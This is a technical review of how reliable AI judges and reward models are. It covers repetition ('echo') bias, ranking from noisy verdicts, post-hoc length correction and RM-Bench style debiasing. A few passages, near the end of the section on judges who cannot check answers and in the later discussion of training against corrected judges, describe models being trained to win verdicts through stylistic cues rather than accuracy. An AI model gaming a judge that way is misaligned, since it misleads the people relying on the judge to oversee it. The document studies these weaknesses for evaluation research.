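One of the cues behind these verdicts was what Remeli and Hardt call *echo*, which occurs when a model keeps writing after its final answer, either repeating a phrase over and over or adding new questions and answers in the same format. An AI classifier found echo in 65% of the answers to BIG-Bench Hard. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. In nearly half of the pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong, exactly one answer contained echo.

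Answers with echo tended to lose, but they also tended to be wrong, so the correlation alone could not show whether the judge was reacting to the repetition or to the errors. To separate these explanations, Remeli and Hardt took pairs in which neither answer had echo and added it to one of them by appending the question and answer three more times, leaving the answer itself unchanged. The judge, o3, compared the two answers without echo, with echo added only to answer A, and with echo added only to answer B.

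On pairs of equal correctness, o3 picked A with probability 0.65 when neither answer had echo. Adding echo to A reduced this to 0.29, and adding it to B raised it to 0.81, a difference of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.57). Repetition changed many verdicts even though it left the content of the answer unchanged. o3 penalised the longer text, as GPT-4 did when Hu and colleagues pasted an answer three times in a row.

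On pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the difference was only 0.07, with an interval from 0.21 in the same direction to 0.06 in the opposite direction. Remeli and Hardt conclude that the judge relies on correctness when only one answer is right. There is strong evidence that the effect is much smaller on these pairs, but weaker evidence that there is no effect, because there were only 108 such pairs. An effect of 0.21 would still matter to anyone relying on a single verdict.

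### How a superficial cue can track accuracy

Echo tends to indicate a weaker model, though it is irrelevant to which of two equally correct answers has better content. Weak models fail to stop more often and also make more mistakes, so a judge that penalises repetition favours stronger models, even on questions where both models are right.

An invented example shows how extreme this can be. A strong model answers 80% of questions correctly and repeats itself in 10% of its answers, while a weak model answers 50% correctly and repeats itself in 90%. Suppose that, within each model, right and wrong answers are equally likely to contain repetition, and that the two models' results are independent. The judge ignores content and picks the answer that doesn't repeat itself, or tosses a coin if both or neither do.

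The strong model wins outright when only the weak one repeats itself, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of comparisons. Both or neither repeat themselves in another 18%, and the strong model wins half of these. Its win rate is 90%, and the ranking is correct. The verdicts are less impressive:

| Which model is right | Questions per 100 | Judge picks the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the strong model | 40 | 36 |
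| Only the weak model | 10 | 1 |
| Both or neither | 50 | Not applicable |

The judge is right on 37 of the 50 questions with one right answer, or 74%. Nearly all of this accuracy comes from favoring the stronger model. When only the weaker model is right, the judge is wrong nine times out of ten.

Adjusting for repetition would make this ranking worse. A regression with a repetition term would attribute all of the strong model's advantage to that term and give the two models equal strength scores. This would over-correct, even though the judge was reacting only to style. In the actual experiment, the four style features did not include repetition, so the correction could remove its influence only indirectly, mainly through length. Some of the agreement between the rankings and accuracy may depend on cues like repetition.

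The cue would be useless in a debate between two copies of the same model. Both copies would repeat themselves equally often, whichever side they defended, so the judge in the example would be right half the time. Even in a debate between different models, the cue would only help the judge identify the model that is generally more accurate, which may be the one defending the wrong answer.

### Accurate rankings from unreliable verdicts

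Real judges can also rank models reasonably well while judging individual answers poorly. Remeli and Hardt had Google's gemma-3-27b-it mark SimpleQA answers as right or wrong. It marked 91% of the attempted answers as correct, although even the three best models were right only 45% to 54% of the time. But the few answers it rejected came mostly from weak models. It rejected 8% to 22% of the answers from each of the three least accurate models, and about 1% to 2% from each of the three most accurate. This difference was enough to put about 84% of model pairs in the right order.

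Errors can also cancel out in a model's overall score. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, had AI judges mark 4,530 answers to questions about solar-cell research. They had calculated the correct answers from a database. Claude Opus 5.5, given passages from the literature but not the correct answers, marked 20.8% of the answers correct, and the true figure was 20.4%. Yet it rejected 33% of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones. The two kinds of error almost balanced because there were about four times as many wrong answers as correct ones. Its ranking of the six question-answering systems had only one of 15 pairs out of order.

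Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, explain when such errors don't change a ranking. They define a judge's bias toward a model as the score the judge gives it minus its true score. The order stays the same if a judge overrates every model by ten percentage points, but it can change if the judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, even when most of its decisions are correct. They prove that, without further assumptions, a judge that agrees with the truth at a rate r can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). For a judge with 90% agreement, the difference must exceed 20 percentage points.

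Their example used answers from Llama 3 70B, which had 79% accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, as the answer key, and the ranking of ten leading models changed greatly. A strong model can lose credit for a right answer when the judge is wrong. Accurate single verdicts therefore don't guarantee an accurate ranking, or vice versa. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) made the same distinction in *JuStRank*, which tested 48 AI judges on ranking models, using Chatbot Arena's human votes as the reference.

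A debate normally ends in one verdict on one question, so later verdicts cannot offset an error. Norman and colleagues measured single verdicts on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs labelled for correctness. Their 21 judges matched between 65% and 96% of the labels, and gpt-oss-120b matched 85%. With an error rate of 15%, the wrong side would win about one debate in seven. The same error rate can be harmless in a ranking built from thousands of comparisons, provided the errors fall evenly across models.

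### Judges who cannot check the answer

Echo had little effect on o3's verdicts when one answer was right and the other wrong, but this may not hold in debates where the judge cannot tell which answer is right. As a reasoning model, o3 could probably solve many of the BIG-Bench Hard problems itself. A judge who cannot solve the problem or follow the arguments may find both answers equally plausible, and repetition or confident wording may then decide the verdict, as it does between two right answers.

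Judges are less accurate when they cannot answer the question themselves. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, mostly to questions about business and finance. They measured the judges' agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.51 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.28 on the others, and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 0.60 and 0.22. When GPT-4o was given a correct reference answer written by a person, it scored 0.80 on the questions it had got wrong.

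This does not establish that judges rely on style when they don't know the answer, since they could have been guessing. Evidence about other biases makes such reliance more plausible. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect AI judges, the bias was largest on ambiguous items and absent on clearly negative ones. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) likewise found that irrelevant labels, such as an author's age or education, influenced judges more when the criteria were open-ended. A direct test would repeat the echo experiment on pairs with one right answer, using a judge that cannot answer the questions, such as gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA.

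A judge that can't check answers can also get the ranking badly wrong. One of the six systems that Han and colleagues tested answered without looking anything up and was right only 4.2% of the time. When the small judge Qwen3-14B had neither the correct answers nor any source material, it accepted 68% of that system's wrong answers and ranked the system first.

Remeli and Hardt limit their conclusions to questions with known answers and leave open whether pairwise rankings are as reliable on open-ended ones. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five AI judges decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where most requests have no single correct answer. They ranked nine models from each judge's verdicts and compared each ranking with one based on human votes on the same comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered two of the 36 model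 pairs differently from the human ranking, and GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently. The rankings were again checked against human preference rather than correctness, but the choice of judge mattered far more than it did for most of Remeli and Hardt's benchmarks.

They also did not test models trained to win comparisons. Echo helps a judge identify weak models only because those models repeat themselves by accident. A developer who trained a weak model to stop after its answer would remove the cue without making the model more accurate. Debate training rewards models for winning verdicts, which puts pressure on them to change their style in order to win. Kenton and colleagues' critic responded to that pressure by writing at length.

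## Length-corrected reward scores, checked against labelled pairs

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) corrected individual verdicts, which adjusting a ranking leaves unchanged. Their judges were mostly reward models, which give each answer a numerical score. The researchers subtracted from each score the score typical of answers of that length, then checked the new verdicts against pairs in which the better answer was known. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points on average. However, the better answer in these pairs was more often the shorter one, which favours any correction against length, and later tests on other material found smaller gains or losses. All of this evidence comes from judges comparing answers, not from debates.

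### Subtracting the typical score for each length

Huang and his colleagues call their method *post-hoc reward calibration*, because it works on scores that a reward model has already given. They treat each score as a sum:

score = calibrated score + bias(length)

The margin between two answers therefore includes the difference between their bias terms. The basic adjustment uses one coefficient for every length, but here the bias can follow any smooth curve, such as one that rises steeply for short answers and then levels off.

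The simplest way to estimate the curve is to average the scores of all answers of similar length. But a narrow range of lengths contains few answers, and the bias may change a lot within a wide one. The main version of the method therefore uses locally weighted regression. For an answer of 1,000 characters, it works as follows:

1. Select the answers closest to 1,000 characters. Huang and colleagues used a third of the data in their large datasets and 90% in the smallest.
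2. Give each one a weight of (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance from 1,000 characters and D is the largest distance in the selection. The weight is 1 at the same length, 0.67 halfway out and 0 at the edge.
3. Fit a straight line of score against length with these weights, and read off its value at 1,000 characters.
4. Repeat the fit with less weight on answers whose scores lie far from the curve, so that a few odd scores do not distort it.
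5. Subtract the final value from the answer's score.

Suppose a reward model gives 2.3 to an answer of 1,200 characters and 2.0 to one of 600. The longer answer leads by 0.3. If the curve gives typical scores of 2.0 and 1.4 for those lengths, subtracting them leaves calibrated scores of 0.3 and 0.6, so the shorter answer wins.

The method needs no labels or retraining, and it corrects 300,000 scores in about 30 seconds on one processor. The curve includes every change in score with length, even changes that reflect real differences in quality. To treat the whole curve as bias without using labels, Huang and colleagues assume that the true quality margin averages zero at every combination of lengths. Across all pairs of a 1,200-character answer and a 600-character answer, for example, the longer answers must be exactly as good as the shorter ones on average. This *independence assumption*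 lets the method separate a judge's preference for length from the quality of long answers, which Xu and colleagues showed is impossible with ordinary verdicts alone. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, for example when every prompt asks for a concise answer.

### Gains on RewardBench

The main test used RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is labelled as better. The researchers took 33 reward models from its public leaderboard in August 2024. Local regression raised their benchmark scores by 2.93 points on average. The best variant, which first subtracted a fixed penalty for each character, raised them by 3.11 points. Four models lost accuracy with the best variant and five with local regression alone, but none lost more than about one point. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

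Models with a stronger preference for length tended to gain more, as one would expect if the method removed a real bias. Gains were smaller, at about 1.6 points, for 46 chat models trained with direct preference optimisation, which judged answers by the probabilities they assigned to them. The simpler averaging method was also riskier with these models. It lowered Qwen1.5-72B-Chat's accuracy from 71.5% to 49.9%, which is about chance level.

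When Huang and colleagues corrected for both length and list formatting, the average gain was 2.58 points, less than when they corrected for length alone. Correcting for formatting alone gave an average gain of 1.86 points. They suggest that the two features overlap, and that their method wrongly treated them as equally important.

How much these gains reflect better accuracy depends on the labels. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) combines four sections whose labels were chosen on different grounds.

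| Section | Pairs | Why the labelled answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,431 | It is correct, and the other contains an error |
| Safety | 740 | It refuses a request that a model should refuse, or answers one that it should answer |
| Chat Hard | 456 | It mostly follows the instruction more exactly than a superficially attractive rival |
| Chat | 358 | A stronger model wrote it, or it had a higher rating, and people then checked the pair |

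Only the Reasoning section consistently has ground-truth labels. The Safety labels record how the researchers wanted a model to behave, and the Chat labels are close to preferences, although checkers removed pairs with factual errors in the favoured answer. Reasoning supplies 48% of the pairs, but the benchmark weights its four sections equally, so correctness determines only a quarter of the score.

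Length correction also has little effect in much of that quarter. Of the Reasoning pairs, 984 compare correct code with faulty code, and the two versions often differ by only one or two tokens, so subtracting a length term hardly changes the margin. The other 447 pairs compare a reference solution to a mathematics problem with a model's wrong one. Length can differ there, but so does the source of the text, so a stylistic difference between reference solutions and model output could be mistaken for a sign of correctness.

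The independence assumption fails on this benchmark. Huang and colleagues report that always picking the shorter answer is right about 60% of the time overall, and 90% on Chat Hard. A correction that reduces judges' preference for long answers can therefore improve accuracy here even if it measures their bias incorrectly. The researchers also multiplied their correction by a constant. A value of 1 removed the correlation with length almost completely, but the average gain was largest at 1.4, where the judges had begun to prefer shorter answers. On a benchmark where longer answers were usually better, the best constant would be below 1.

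### When removing style helps

A small calculation shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a judge sees a content signal C and a style signal S in each pair, with positive values favouring the correct side. Given which side is correct, the signals are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. C has a mean of 0.5, so content favours the correct side more often than not. The judge gives each signal a weight of 1, so its verdict is right when its margin for the correct side, C + S, is positive.

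If style has nothing to do with the truth, S has a mean of 0. The margin then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √2, so the chance that it is positive is Φ(0.5/√2) = 63.8%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing S leaves C, which has the same mean and a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy rises to Φ(0.5) = 69.1% because style was only adding noise.

If S also has a mean of 0.5, perhaps because the correct side has more evidence to present, the judge's accuracy before the adjustment is Φ(1/√2) = 76.0%. Removing style again leaves only C and gives 69.1%, which is now a loss of almost seven points. The judge and the adjustment are the same in both cases, and only the relationship between style and truth differs.

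The best weight for style follows from the same formula. If style has a mean of m and the judge gives it a weight of w, accuracy is

Φ[ (0.5 + wm) / √(1 + w²) ]

This is highest where the derivative of the expression in brackets is zero:

m(1 + w²) − w(0.5 + wm) = 0

The terms in w² cancel, leaving w = m/0.5 = 2m. The best weight is the mean of the style signal divided by the mean of the content signal, so style deserves influence in proportion to how well it indicates the truth. (With unequal variances, each mean is first divided by its variance.)

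| Mean of style signal | Accuracy of following style alone | Judge as it is (weight 1) | Style removed (weight 0) | Best weight | Accuracy at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 57.0% | 69.1% | −0.5 | 71.2% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 63.8% | 69.1% | 0 | 69.1% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 70.2% | 69.1% | 0.5 | 71.2% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 1 | 76.0% |

Removing style completely is best only when style is unrelated to the truth. For this judge, it is still better than doing nothing as long as m is below 0.207, where (0.5 + m)/√2 equals 0.5. At that point, a judge that followed style alone would be right 58% of the time. An analyst with some labelled pairs can check how often the longer side is correct before deciding whether to correct for length. On RewardBench, the longer answer is better about 40% of the time, as in the first row of the table. The best weight in that row is negative,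 which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that the ideal correction went past zero. However, the invented numbers do not describe any real reward model, and real signals are rarely independent.

An analyst without labels can do worse than if they had removed style completely. Suppose m is 0.5 and the analyst estimates the style coefficient by regressing margins on style differences, with the two sides of each pair in random order. Sides with more style also tend to have better content, so the estimated coefficient includes part of the effect of content. The covariance between the two signals is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the variance of the style difference is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The estimated coefficient is therefore 1 + 0.25/1.25 = 1.2 instead of 1.

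Subtracting 1.2 × S leaves C − 0.2 × S, which has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.02. Accuracy falls from 76.0% to 65.3%. The adjusted margins are uncorrelated with style, so the correction fully passes the usual diagnostic.

### Repaired and spoiled verdicts

A correction *repairs* a verdict when it turns a wrong one into a right one, and *spoils* a verdict when it does the opposite. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 labelled pairs before and after a correction:

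| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 600 | 50 |
| Wrong before | 70 | 280 |

The correction repairs 70 verdicts and spoils 50. Accuracy rises from 65% to 67%, a gain of two percentage points.

McNemar's test asks whether such a gain could easily be due to chance. It ignores the 880 verdicts that stayed right or stayed wrong. If the correction were useless, each reversal would be equally likely to repair or to spoil a verdict, and about 60 of each would be expected. The test statistic is

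(70 − 50)² / (70 + 50) = 3.33

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07. A useless correction that reversed 120 verdicts would produce a difference at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 7% of the time. The evidence for an improvement is therefore weak, even with 1,000 pairs. If 2,000 pairs gave twice as many reversals of each type, the gain would still be two points but the p-value would be about 0.01.

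This version of the test approximates a binomial distribution with a normal one, and MedCalc's *McNemar test* gives 25 reversals as the conventional minimum. Some software applies a continuity correction, subtracting 1 from the difference before squaring it, which raises the p-value here to 0.08. The correction matters more when there are few reversals. In an R-universe example with nine changes in one direction and two in the other, it raises the p-value from 0.035 to 0.070. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013) compares several versions and favours the uncorrected test, or a variant called mid-p, over the exact test.

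The net gain alone does not show how reliable a correction is. One that repaired 20 verdicts and spoiled none would also gain two points, but a useless correction would almost never do that (p = 0.000002). Users might prefer the correction that spoiled none, since it makes no right verdict wrong. Huang and colleagues noted that accuracy can hide reversals that cancel out, and counted how many verdicts each correction reversed. Local regression reversed few verdicts for models with little preference for length, but their count does not separate repaired verdicts from spoiled ones.

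Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) give a partial breakdown in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They applied Huang and colleagues' local regression to two reward models and split the RewardBench pairs by whether the better answer was longer or shorter.

| Reward model | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, before | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
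| FsfairX, after | 93.5% | 86.0% | 90.1% |
| GRM, before | 89.9% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| GRM, after | 90.6% | 88.4% | 88.7% |

Before correction, FsfairX clearly favoured longer answers. The length correction made it less accurate on pairs where the longer answer was better and more accurate on pairs where the shorter one was. The gain was larger than the loss, so overall accuracy rose by 3.4 points. GRM was already almost equally accurate on both kinds of pair, and the correction slightly lowered its overall accuracy. On RM-Bench, where style favours the correct answer in some comparisons and the incorrect one in others, FsfairX's overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

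McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. RewardBench's code pairs use the same 164 programming problems in six languages, and a correction may well reverse a model's preferences on several versions of one problem together. Treating these reversals as separate evidence makes the p-value too small. Gains for 33 reward models are also not 33 independent confirmations, because all the models judged the same pairs and a correction that suits those pairs will help many models at once.

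### Fixed penalties and circular references

Huang and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that subtracts 0.001 points for every character. This fixed penalty notably improved results on RewardBench. They then used eight reward models with strong length preferences to rank 184 AI models by their AlpacaEval answers. The penalty brought most of these rankings closer to the reference rankings, but it moved internlm2-7b-reward's ranking further away and did not improve Eurus-RM-7b's.

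The effect of a fixed penalty depends on the scale of the scores. It takes 0.6 points off an answer with 600 extra characters, which may reverse many verdicts from a model whose scores are close together but almost none from a model whose scores are widely spread. The effect also depends on how much the answers differ in length. About 60% of RewardBench pairs differ by less than 600 characters, compared with under 40% of AlpacaEval pairs, so the same penalty has a larger effect on AlpacaEval. Local regression estimates how scores vary with length in each model's own units. With Eurus-RM-7b as the judge, the researchers measured how much win rates depended on requests for concise or detailed answers. The result was 37.8% under the penalty and 11.8% under local regression.

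The reference rankings came from length-controlled AlpacaEval and from Chatbot Arena, with and without an adjustment for length. The corrected rankings usually agreed more closely with the adjusted Arena ranking than with the unadjusted one from the same month. Huang and colleagues took this as further validation of their method, but the argument is partly circular because the adjusted Arena ranking had been through a similar correction.

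Suppose human voters and an AI judge both measure the quality of three models perfectly, and better models write longer answers because their answers are more complete. An analyst mistakes the effect of length for bias and subtracts the same length term from both rankings.

| Model | True quality | Length term | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
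| C | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Before the subtraction, the judge and human rankings are both A, B, C, which is correct. Afterwards, both are B, C, A. The corrected judge's ranking exactly matches the adjusted human ranking but differs from the unadjusted one on two of the three pairs of models. Huang and colleagues counted this pattern in their method's favour, but in this example the correction only made the rankings worse. A *circular reference* like this can't reveal an error that it shares with the method being tested.

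The circularity is only partial, because LMSYS estimated the Arena's length term from human votes, while the correction to a reward model comes from that model's own scores. The two could still have disagreed about everything other than length. The corrected rankings also moved closer to the unadjusted Arena rankings, and one reached a correlation of 0.975 with the February 2024 version. This comparison avoids the circularity, but it measures agreement with voters rather than correctness.

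The same problem affects the other ranking, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, which sets its length term to zero. A judge with less preference for length will therefore tend to match it better, whether or not the preference was justified. The problem also affects Huang and colleagues' third test, which used corrected scores to choose training examples for chat models. One model, based on Llama 3 8B, reached a length-controlled win rate of 50.5% with examples chosen using corrected scores, compared with 41.0% using uncorrected scores.

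Their results on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, are more independent. Training on uncorrected scores lowered the average for one model based on Gemma 2 9B from 63.7 to 55.3. Correcting the scores reduced such losses, but the fixed penalty did too.

### Fitting the correction on separate data

Huang and colleagues fitted the length curve for RewardBench to the same 5,970 answers on which they tested it. They used no labels in the regression, so it contained no information about which answers were better. But the fall in correlation with length from 0.29 to 0.02 was almost guaranteed. Subtracting a straight line fitted by least squares leaves zero correlation with length in that data, whatever caused the original relationship, and subtracting a local regression leaves almost none. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Reward Bias Substitution* as passing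 the test by construction.

The danger is greater when the correction is chosen using the labels, as the constant of 1.4 was. If 20 useless corrections each reverse 120 of 1,000 verdicts at random, the net gain from each averages zero, with a standard deviation of √120, or about 11 verdicts. If the corrections are independent, the best of the 20 will gain about 20 verdicts on average. That is two percentage points, as much as in the McNemar example, and the gain would disappear on new pairs.

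In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested Huang and colleagues' correction on separate data with ground-truth labels. They had a small language model write 64 solutions to each mathematics problem from GSM8K. They fitted the length curve on 512 problems and tested it on 807 others. For each of five reward models, they checked whether the highest-scoring solution to each problem was correct.

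The length correction lowered the five reward models' average accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%. Most of the loss came from one model, which fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The other four changed by 0.6 points or less. Four of the five, including the one with the large loss, were recent models whose developers had tried to prevent a preference for length, so there was less bias to remove than in 2024.

The correction also introduced a bias towards longer solutions in these four models' scores. Among solutions to the same problem, the correlation between score and length was between −0.02 and +0.03 before the correction and between +0.07 and +0.15 after it. This is probably because harder problems lead to longer solutions and lower scores. Pooling all problems therefore makes long solutions' scores look unfairly low, and the correction raises them. Within a single problem, the original scores had no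 such bias, so the added points favour the longer solution.

On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four recent models then scored shorter answers higher, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction, regardless of its earlier direction. A debate judge always compares two sides of the same question, so an analyst correcting its verdicts should estimate the effect of length from differences within questions, using questions outside the test.

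Even a good result on separate pairs may not hold if developers train models against the corrected judge. Debate training similarly optimizes models against a judge. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that will lower quality after such training, even if the true quality of every answer is known. In one experiment, they trained a small Llama model to maximize a reward model's score minus a length penalty. With the strongest penalty, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on factual questions fell from 56% to 41% and the model expressed more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty neither lowered accuracy nor raised expressed confidence.

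Labels can also replace the independence assumption. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Longer solutions were more often wrong, so some of the fall in scores with length was justified. But among solutions to the same problem that were all correct or all wrong, longer ones still scored lower, with a correlation of −0.43. The researchers used 512 labelled examples to estimate the effect of length separately among correct and incorrect solutions, and subtracted only that effect, which keeps the difference in score between right and wrong solutions. With a cut-off fitted to the same examples, the corrected scores classified 93.4% of them correctly. Accuracy on new examples is likely to be somewhat lower.

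Estimating the style coefficient this way in the two-signal calculation would give 1, the judge's true weight, instead of 1.2. Subtracting the style term would then give an accuracy of 69.1% instead of 65.3%, still well below the uncorrected judge's 76.0%. Measuring exactly how much a judge responds to length doesn't show how much it should respond. To determine that, the analyst has to count the verdicts that the correction repairs and those it spoils, using labelled pairs not used in the fitting.

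## Debiased reward models, checked with style set for and against the truth

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), another benchmark for reward models, avoids RewardBench's bias towards shorter answers by presenting every correct and every incorrect answer in the same three styles. It can therefore measure accuracy separately when style favours the correct answer, neither answer or the incorrect answer. Several methods have since made reward models more accurate when style favours the incorrect answer, but less accurate when it favours the correct one. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often each situation arises. None of these studies tests judges of debates.

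### One question in nine pairings

RM-Bench has 1,327 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, usually both written by GPT-4o. For mathematics and programming, known solutions and unit tests determine which answer is correct. For general questions, GPT-4o inserted a factual error into a correct answer, and people checked both versions. For safety questions, as in RewardBench, the "correct" answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one.

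GPT-4o's original answers are detailed and use Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each answer as detailed plain text and as a short summary. Pairing each of the three versions of the correct answer with each of the three versions of the incorrect one gives nine pairs.

One question asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect one calls it quantum entanglement. In the short versions, this is the only word that differs. Suppose a judge gives the correct answer 0.3 points more for its content, and also adds 0.4 points to any detailed answer and 0.6 to any formatted one. Its margins for the correct side are then:

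| Correct answer | Against short incorrect | Against detailed incorrect | Against formatted incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | +0.3 (Normal) | −0.1 (Hard) | −0.3 (Hard) |
| Detailed | +0.7 (Easy) | +0.3 (Normal) | +0.1 (Hard) |
| Formatted | +0.9 (Easy) | +0.5 (Easy) | +0.3 (Normal) |

A pairing is *Easy* if the correct answer has the more elaborate style, *Normal* if the styles match, and *Hard* if the incorrect answer is more elaborate. This judge gets every Easy and Normal pairing right but only one of the three Hard ones.

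The scores are invented, but a real reward model behaved similarly on this topic. URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a short correct answer, 4.47 to the same answer with the wrong term, and 4.66 to a longer answer with the wrong term. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the 2024 tests, was right in 89.0% of Easy pairings, 74.7% of Normal pairings and 46.6% of Hard pairings, where random guessing would average 50%.

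The overall score averages the three splits. Easy and Hard count equally, so across the splits an elaborate style is no more likely to accompany a correct answer than an incorrect one. The rewrites are imperfect, however, because a summary can lose content as well as words.

### Retraining on reweighted preferences

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reduced a reward model's preference for style by changing how much each training example counted. Their model was based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, and its training data were 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The method has five steps:

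1. Train a reward model with every pair counting equally.
2. Sample many slightly altered versions of it. For each version, record the loss (a measure of how badly its scores predict the labels) on the training pairs and on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench.
3. Calculate how the losses vary together. If versions with a low loss on one training pair also tend to have a low loss on Hard, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on Hard.
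4. Set a target for the three losses, and find the smallest change in the weights that should move them in that direction. The main target was (2, −1, −2), which means raising the loss on Easy and lowering it on Normal and Hard.
5. Train a new model with the new weights. If a weight is negative, swap the preferred and rejected answers. This happened to 5.3% of pairs.

A second version of the method used fifteen losses, one for each split in each of five subject categories, and was meant to leave Normal unchanged. It swapped the answers in 18.1% of pairs. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

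| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-loss target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the three-loss target, the model's score rose 14.2 points on Hard and fell 14.0 on Easy, so its overall score hardly changed. The fifteen-loss target gave a better trade-off between Hard and Easy on RM-Bench, but it lowered the score on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the three-loss target.

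This method retrains the reward model instead of subtracting a style adjustment from its scores, so it can change any verdict, including verdicts on answers in the same style. The RM-Bench results are also less independent than they look, because the losses that defined the target came from the same comparisons later used to measure success. The target explicitly included worse performance on Easy and better performance on Hard. RewardBench 2 shares no prompts or answers with RM-Bench or the training data, but Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing the target and the strength of the reweighting, so it is not a fully held-out test either.

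The results differ widely between subjects, which the overall figures don't show. On general questions, the three-loss target removed the gap between Easy and Hard, as accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5% on Easy and rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on Hard. On programming questions it changed almost nothing, and Hard accuracy stayed at about 29%.

The largest loss was on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response is a helpful answer, and the incorrect one is a refusal. Easy accuracy on these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, and Normal accuracy from 92.2% to 75.4%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the loss to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a helpful answer to a refusal less than half as long. The reweighting had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. When they set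 these weights back to 1 and retrained, the loss on Easy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall gain on Hard was still 14.6 points. Helpful answers are naturally longer than refusals, so length is evidence of the correct response to these questions, and the reweighting had over-corrected for it.

Reweighting pairs by length alone could not replace the more complicated calculation. In a single run, Wang and colleagues reweighted pairs using only the difference in word count. Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3% and RewardBench 2 accuracy dropped by 9.4 points. They matched the strength of this reweighting to their own method instead of tuning it, so a milder version might do better.

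### Switching off formatting features

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed a reward model's internal calculations without retraining it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which have a recognisable meaning, such as one that responds to the asterisks that mark bold text. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted and one plain, and identified the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. They then set these features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

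Across six reward models, accuracy on Hard rose by an average of 7.3 points, with a largest gain of 10.3, and accuracy on Easy fell by an average of 5.1. Accuracy on Normal fell for all six models, by an average of 1.0 point. When Sun and colleagues identified the features from RM-Bench's own answers instead, one model gained 13.2 points on Hard and lost 6.9 on Easy. That gain on Hard is close to the result of Wang and colleagues' three-loss target.

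Another, cruder method subtracted the average difference in internal activity between formatted and plain answers. This raised one model's Hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5%, but Easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8%, and Normal accuracy from 74.9% to 54.0%, not far above chance. The model now strongly favoured plainer answers and barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. A judge that always chose the plainer answer would score 100% on Hard without considering the content.

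### Why gains on Hard do not show better reading

Subtracting a style term changes the margin by c × (style difference), so if both answers have identical style features, the verdict stays the same whatever the value of c. A curved length correction also leaves the verdict unchanged when the answers are equally long, because it subtracts the same amount from each. Neither adjustment can correct a judge that prefers the wrong answer (entanglement) to the right one (superposition) when the two match in style. Such adjustments can raise accuracy on Hard only by removing a style bias that kept the judge from a verdict it could otherwise reach.

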